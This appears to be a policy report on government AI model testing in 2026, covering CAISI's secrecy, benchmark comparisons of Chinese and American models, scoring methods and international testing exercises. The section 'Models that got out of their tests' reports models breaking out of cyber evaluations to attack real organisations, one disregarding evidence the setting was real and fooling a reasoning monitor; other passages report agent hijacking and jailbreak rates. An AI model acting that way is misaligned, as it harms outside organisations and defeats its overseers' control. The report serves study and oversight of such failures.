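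Nobody has explained publicly why the two July reports appeared. Both concerned Chinese models, which CAISI was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan, publishing where appropriate. Officials might have exempted foreign models from the halt or approved each report separately. The original reason for the halt is also hard to reconcile with what followed. If CAISI had to stop publishing only while agencies implemented the order, it could have resumed once they finished the framework in August.

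One of the two July reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), includes scores for American models as a comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The public could therefore learn how well these models attack software, but neither July report was devoted to a new American model.

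Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August that CAISI had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its assessments of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report covers general capabilities, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on political content. The Action Plan had specifically asked for that work, so the omission is hard to attribute to the plan or to the cyber order.

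### The case for secrecy

A test loses value when its questions leak. A developer can then train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score measures memory more than skill. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that on standard coding benchmarks its model GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models. On a software test that CAISI had created and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This illustrates why an evaluator would want questions that no developer has seen, though it does not prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions, because the tests measured somewhat different skills.

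CAISI kept its test questions secret without classifying anything. It published the score and a description of the test, which asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. In July, NIST started another programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers, ExecutiveGov reported. The need to protect test questions therefore justifies withholding little beyond the questions themselves.

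Publishing test results can also help attackers. Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, accepts that classifying the tests prevents adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If a report revealed that a model could break into a particular make of industrial controller, criminals would know which model to use and what to attack, perhaps months before every factory had installed a fix. AP compared AI testing with car safety, where the government publishes its crash tests, but the comparison is imperfect because crash test results don't help anyone cause a crash.

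This argument is strong for specific, unfixed weaknesses but much weaker for general scores. An attacker learns little from Mythos Preview's score of 57.2% beyond what the publicity around the model had already suggested. A warning can also help defenders more than attackers. The warning about Kimi K3's weak safeguards came four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model freely downloadable. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have discovered the weakness by trying it, but a company defending its network might never have checked.

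A Semafor columnist offered a different justification, arguing that the framework's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations, so a government would naturally keep it private. This is probably the most realistic account of why an intelligence agency would want the job. It is less reassuring as a reason to trust the agency with safety, because an agency that wants to use a newly discovered flaw against a foreign target has a reason to delay telling the people who could fix it.

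### Who would check the NSA?

The main critics ask for less than full publication. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

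The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), two advocacy groups, led a letter from more than two dozen organisations on 9 September. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also worried about competition, because if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers cannot prepare for them, and the large companies may shape them.

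Publishing the procedure seems unlikely to help an attacker, who gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, who signs the decision or how a company can challenge it. The senators asked for this kind of information in August, including how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that posed an unacceptable risk. They warned that unpredictable decisions could push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June action against Anthropic. The timing alone does not show that the action caused the rise.

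Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If it were published, honest developers would know when to come forward, but a less honest one might adjust a model to score just below it. In a voluntary scheme, however, a developer can avoid review by not submitting the model. The risk of gaming would matter much more if review became compulsory.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the testers. Transformer observed that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or found a great deal and reported it confidentially, and Congress may not be able to either. Hickok pointed out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes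 for lawmakers.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, focused on the NSA director's double role. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. A badly designed test might miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and the people who approved the test would also review the result.

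Liu proposes keeping the tests classified and having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit or university-run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud-computing services for federal use. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

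An extra assessor would take time and money, as Liu concedes, and the 30-day window leaves little time. The assessors would also not be fully independent, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose them and already pays several of them. They would be well protected from pressure by OpenAI or Anthropic but less so from pressure by the department. A second group of experts could still find technical errors that the NSA had missed, which is the problem Liu set out to solve. The public would still need another way to learn how well the system worked.

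### Is there anything to publish yet?

The Semafor columnist thought the critics were assuming too much. He wrote that the government was not hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress. Nobody fully understands how large language models work or can certify one as safe, so a published framework might give the public more confidence than the science justifies.

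He has a point about the tests, because publishing an immature threshold could make a poor measure hard to change, especially if courts or customers began to rely on it. But the White House described the framework as final in August, and by September OpenAI had put a model through a review. If the procedure is ready for companies to use, it is ready to publish. NIST regularly publishes drafts of its guidance so that outsiders can find the mistakes, which is most useful when the work is immature.

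## What do government tests measure, and what have they found?

Between September 2025 and July 2026 CAISI published assessments of at least five Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. The assessments are still the best public evidence of how the centre works. All five models are open-weight, meaning they can be freely downloaded (at the time of CAISI's test, Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights), so CAISI could do most of this work without the developers' cooperation.

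### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

On 30 September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more of the tasks.

CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email on someone's behalf. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

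Those security figures apply to downloaded copies. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. An online service can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks, so the results are more useful to a business hosting the model than to someone using DeepSeek's website.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi and V3.1 each solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, and GPT-5 scored 91.8%.

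Kimi's answers on political topics depended on the language of the question. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

By spring 2026 CAISI had a more systematic method, which it applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro. It published the results on 1 May. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains:

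| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
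| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Two of the nine tests used private, held-out questions. One was PortBench, CAISI's test of rewriting software tools. The other was a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not run 30 tests and report only the nine on which the Chinese model did worst. DeepSeek could choose which scores to include in its own technical report, and those scores put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

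DeepSeek's claim holds up for some skills. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and trailed by one point on the fifth. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Two of those three were the held-out tests, as one would expect if V4 Pro had seen some public questions during training. But the mathematics tests are also so easy for current models that there is little room for a gap.

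CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as capable and not much more expensive per token. It used the total cost of tasks that both models solved, since list prices can mislead when one model uses more tokens than another. It left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In the September 2025 comparison, by contrast, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

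### How scores become months

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who answers hard questions correctly is probably better than one who answers only easy ones, and a question that only the best students get right is probably hard. The method estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, on one scale. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

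If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), depend only on the difference between the two. CAISI reports ability in points, much like a chess rating. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI stated that the odds increase tenfold for every 400 points, so 200 extra points multiply them by about 3.16.

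Each 200-point gain roughly triples a model's odds of success. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points better has odds of roughly 3 to 1, or about a 75% chance, and one 400 points better has odds of roughly 9 to 1, or about 90%. A third 200-point gain adds only about six percentage points, so easy tests are poor at separating strong models.

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Average benchmark scores usually differ by less than this, because benchmarks include tasks that nearly all models solve and tasks that hardly any do.

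To find the lag, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date. V4 Pro reached 800 points in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 reached about the same level in August 2025. Over those months the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points, or 57 a month, so CAISI's margin of error of 28 points for V4 Pro changes the lag by only about half a month either way.

The choice of tests matters far more than that. The tests DeepSeek selected implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI also gave its five domains equal weight, and more weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag. CAISI used the simplest version of item response theory because it was easy to use and predicted results well. That version gives each model a single ability score, which only roughly describes a model that excels at mathematics and struggles with hacking.

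A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American progress doubled in speed, a gap of 460 points would represent four months instead of eight, although the Chinese model would be just as far behind in ability. This may explain part of a disagreement that The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a fairly steady gap. The two scales use different tests and space their points differently, so both charts could be accurate.

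### Britain's comparison, and two different gaps

In July 2026 UK AISI published its own estimate, for hacking only, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper uses two methods to compare V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

One method was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for people with some technical background but little security experience, and eight needed a security expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other method was a set of simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones.

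The table sets the British results beside CAISI's.

| Chinese model | Tester and test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
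| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments agree closely where they measured nearly the same thing. Using different tasks, both found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. In CAISI's overall figures, China's lag shrank by two months between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but some of that improvement may come from a change in the tests. The July results included no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

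The gap was larger on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks. A likely reason is that small weaknesses add up over a long attack. A model with a 98% chance of passing each of 32 steps would finish about half the time, while a model with a 95% chance would finish less than a fifth of the time. In real attempts a model can retry a step, which reduces this effect, but GLM-5.2 did keep pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

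Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests, so the lag had shrunk. UK AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 was an early sign that catching up with the top American models in cyberattack ability might take a while. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI found that the American models managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 managed it in none. Even so, Kimi K3 got six steps further through The Last Ones on average than GLM-5.2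 had.

The testers called this assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. A model that is poor at attacking V8 might do better against a badly configured office network.

Price also matters to defenders, and a comparison that gives every model the same number of tokens does not show it. At advertised rates, one full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though the extra attempts would not help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step.

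By late November, estimates had changed again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited a September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models and suggested that it could grow to nine months, partly because Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Opus 5.5.

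### A chemistry test

CAISI also develops tests with private companies. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it began with the centre in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached about 67%.

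The results on safeguards were more worrying, because models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' judgements of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts'.

Scale describes DualChem as a way to study uplift for novices, but a model's accuracy measures this only indirectly, at best. A novice might not know which question to ask, might not notice which half of the answers are wrong, or might have found the right ones in a textbook. DualChem is better suited to comparing models and to checking whether a developer's safeguards distinguish between risky and harmless chemistry.

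### How the set-up changes the score

In a hacking or programming test, a model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. CAISI used the same basic scaffold for every model on most of these tests. It limited models to 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. A token the model writes counts as one, and a token it reads counts as a small fraction of one. These limits are tight, and CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limit.

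Even small choices in how a test is run can affect scores. On the mathematics tests, a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which mostly gives instructions for laying out the answer, raised scores by 5 to 10%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint report with Britain, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier.

CAISI answers that equal conditions keep the comparison fair even if every score is somewhat low. It also used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out mistakes in how it ran the model. That is a sensible check, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so a matching score is weak evidence that the scaffold elicited V4 Pro's full ability at hacking, one of the areas where it did badly.

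Equal conditions may also favour models that happen to suit the scaffold. UK AISI thought its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tuned anything for them. If so, the true lag is a little shorter than published. Each Chinese model still matched the same American ones when the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

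Some of the tests are small, which makes their results noisier. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so V4 Pro's five-point lead over Opus 4.6 is a difference of one and a half problems. CAISI used 30 prompts to test whether models refuse malicious hacking requests, and 10 tasks to check for refusals during exploit development. GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10, which is a clear result, but a 60% refusal rate on so few tasks would have meant little.

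A test can become too easy even when its questions are kept private. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to biology tests and found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models. A smaller group of hard tasks still did. Recent models had improved most on these hard tasks, which are also thought to be the most relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test would have hidden much of that improvement.

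### Can a government rank its rivals fairly?

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". That suspicion is reasonable, because when CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's best protection against the charge is that it fixed the benchmarks in advance, gave every model the same budget and published the formula. Outsiders can rerun the public tests, but they have to trust CAISI's PortBench results and its statement that it fixed the benchmarks in advance. CAISI could let outsiders verify the timing next time by registering its benchmarks publicly before a model comes out.

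CAISI's findings do not look like propaganda, because some of them favour Chinese models. It reported in May that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent, and in July that a Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. Britain, which has less at stake in the ranking, got a similar result when it tested models' hacking ability. Bias is more likely to lie in the choice of which models get a public report. CAISI would not have issued a press release if an American company's model had failed a safeguard test.

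The size of the gap matters because American politicians and executives use it to argue about regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Measuring the lead at eight months cannot settle the argument if people on one side would still want a larger lead at sixteen months.

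### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026, models attacked real organisations while writing in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. Testers were already worried about the opposite problem, that models would recognise when they were being tested.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another case on 4 August and Meta disclosed one on 5 August.

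Government testers had the same problem. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. The institute had run the challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

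Some accounts give three Anthropic cases and others give four because Anthropic updated its published count. Its July search missed a set of test records, which staff found in August while gathering material for an investigation Anthropic had asked METR to conduct. Those records contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million records and finding nothing else as serious.

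There were more runs than cases because one case consisted of four runs against the same target. The three cases in July covered six runs, and the four in September covered seven. Neither total includes the British incident, although it involved an Anthropic model.

Some of these cases share a cause. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI (in its August disclosure) were all using test environments from the same outside firm, Irregular, and a configuration error had left those environments connected to the internet. Griffin and Metz reported the link in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Counting the companies affected therefore overstates the number of separate failures. The shared cause also reveals a weakness in the testing industry, because one supplier's mistake affected three of the largest developers at once. OpenAI's Hugging Face case was different, since those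 models broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

A capability test can be more dangerous than ordinary use when safeguards are switched off. Anthropic concluded that developers should secure test environments as strictly as any other system that runs their models, and that outside suppliers should meet the same standard. Someone also has to read the records, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find the January case for more than six months.

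The incidents also cast doubt on behaviour tests. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misconduct this severe, and it had never tried a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real. In July it attributed the cases mainly to the faulty set-up and accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, because Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. One of its automated monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the case.

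Anthropic then rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time. Nobody can tell from that result how often they would do the same on the real internet, and running the test there would be indefensible.

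Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House finalised its voluntary hacking tests days after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed in September to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. A government that asks for more hacking tests also needs to ask where they will run and who will monitor them, because the tests could otherwise cause some of the attacks they are meant to prevent.

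## How do Britain and other countries test models without powers to regulate?

The UK AI Security Institute has several times CAISI's budget but no greater legal power. Its influence comes from expertise that companies want, and from free software and shared exercises that have spread its methods to other governments.

### A testing body inside a ministry

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI safety summit ended at Bletchley Park. The institute replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had started work four months earlier, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its job was to test new models before and after release. The risks it would study ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's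 *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The Labour government narrowed that remit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the new priorities, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change", so perhaps it had never spent much time on bias. CAISI changed its name and focus less than four months later.

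UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. DSIT (2025) planned to give it slightly less, £60 million a year, from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million for testing and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no period for the money, but if spread over the same four years, it would raise the institute's planned funding by half.

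Working inside a ministry gives the institute direct access to policymakers, but it also puts the testers in the same department as officials who want investment from the companies they test. DSIT announced the institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. The October 2026 package included a government biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. None of this is evidence that the institute has toned down a finding, but the government now has several reasons to stay on good terms with companies that can decide whether to give its testers access.

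Parliament has also had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

### Why companies let the institute in

The argument for voluntary access is that a company will show more to a scientist than to a regulator. A developer that hands over an unfinished model and explains how its safeguards work also reveals its weaknesses. If the recipient can impose fines, the company's lawyers will presumably want it to disclose less. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies and stressed that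 its staff were scientists, not politicians.

Companies also get help finding and fixing flaws before many people use a system, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse testing, or cooperate for years and then stop. Some have already refused. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley to allow it. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company is about the strongest penalty such a scheme allows, but it could damage the trust that the scheme depends on.

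The institute has since tested several of the most capable American models, so its access has evidently improved. But it may also depend on whether Washington accepts foreign governments as trusted partners under its new framework.

### Inspect, a common tool without a rule

UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the results. Inspect then runs the same test on different models and logs what happened, including the commands an agent gave and the output it received.

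AI companies use different formats for messages and for "tool calls", the requests a model makes to run a program or open a file. If the testing software misreads one company's format, the model appears to fail a task that it solved. During a joint exercise in 2025, UK AISI suggested code for translating the companies' formats into the standard formats of the Inspect testing software, so that testers in Britain, Australia and the European Union could compare their results.

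An institute that borrows a test written in Inspect also adopts many of its author's decisions, such as what counts as a correct answer. It can change them, but keeping them is easier and makes its results comparable with everyone else's. A common method can spread this way without a treaty or regulation. But Singapore runs tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and two teams that both use Inspect can still choose different prompts and token limits.

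### Three testers, one model, different scores

Institutes and offices from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

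The network's first joint test, just before the launch, is still its clearest demonstration of why a common method matters. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two of the tests:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | Prompt for the reading test |
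|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes' programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of space for its reasoning. The three teams found this by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. After they corrected these differences, the scores nearly matched.

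They could not correct the gap in reading comprehension in the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, which raised the model's score. Whether that is good practice depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do should try hard to get a high score, while one who wants to know how it performs for an ordinary user might not.

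The British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart, although their published margins of error were only plus or minus 0.4 and 0.3 points respectively. Those margins cover chance variation within one set-up and leave out the effect of changing the set-up. If a law had applied to models scoring above 80 on this test, Llama would have been covered based on the American institute's score and exempt based on the other two institutes' scores.

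### Testing agents together

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested models' safeguards in ten languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this exercise, in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the part on hacking.

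In Singapore's part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a password hidden among messages that the agent had to post online. The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, although some failures were technical. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the results. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The automated judges were usually too lenient, and might pass an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question.

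The human reviewers also disagreed with each other at times. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent could send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some reviewers marked doubtful cases "pass" or "fail", while others were more willing to mark them as impossible to assess. An AI company facing a legal penalty would contest these cases.

For the hacking part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office started from a common set-up, giving two open models ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect, but the choice of benchmark had a large one. On the easier of the two benchmarks, each model solved about half the tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts were nearly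 as informative as ten.

Doubling the token limit hardly helped these models. One ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but it had wasted most of them. A standard token budget based on this exercise would have led testers to badly underestimate what 2026 models such as Mythos Preview could do, because those models could use far more tokens.

### Who holds the controls

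*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable, and Kenya's staff were best placed to notice mistakes in it.

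National wealth does not fully explain this division. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, although Canada has a dedicated institute with a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis. But an institute that has only labelled other people's results has had little practice at repeating a test on its own, which it would need to do if its government wanted to regulate.

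The United States and its AI testing centre, CAISI, took no part in the third exercise, but the other members still used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

### Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Australia

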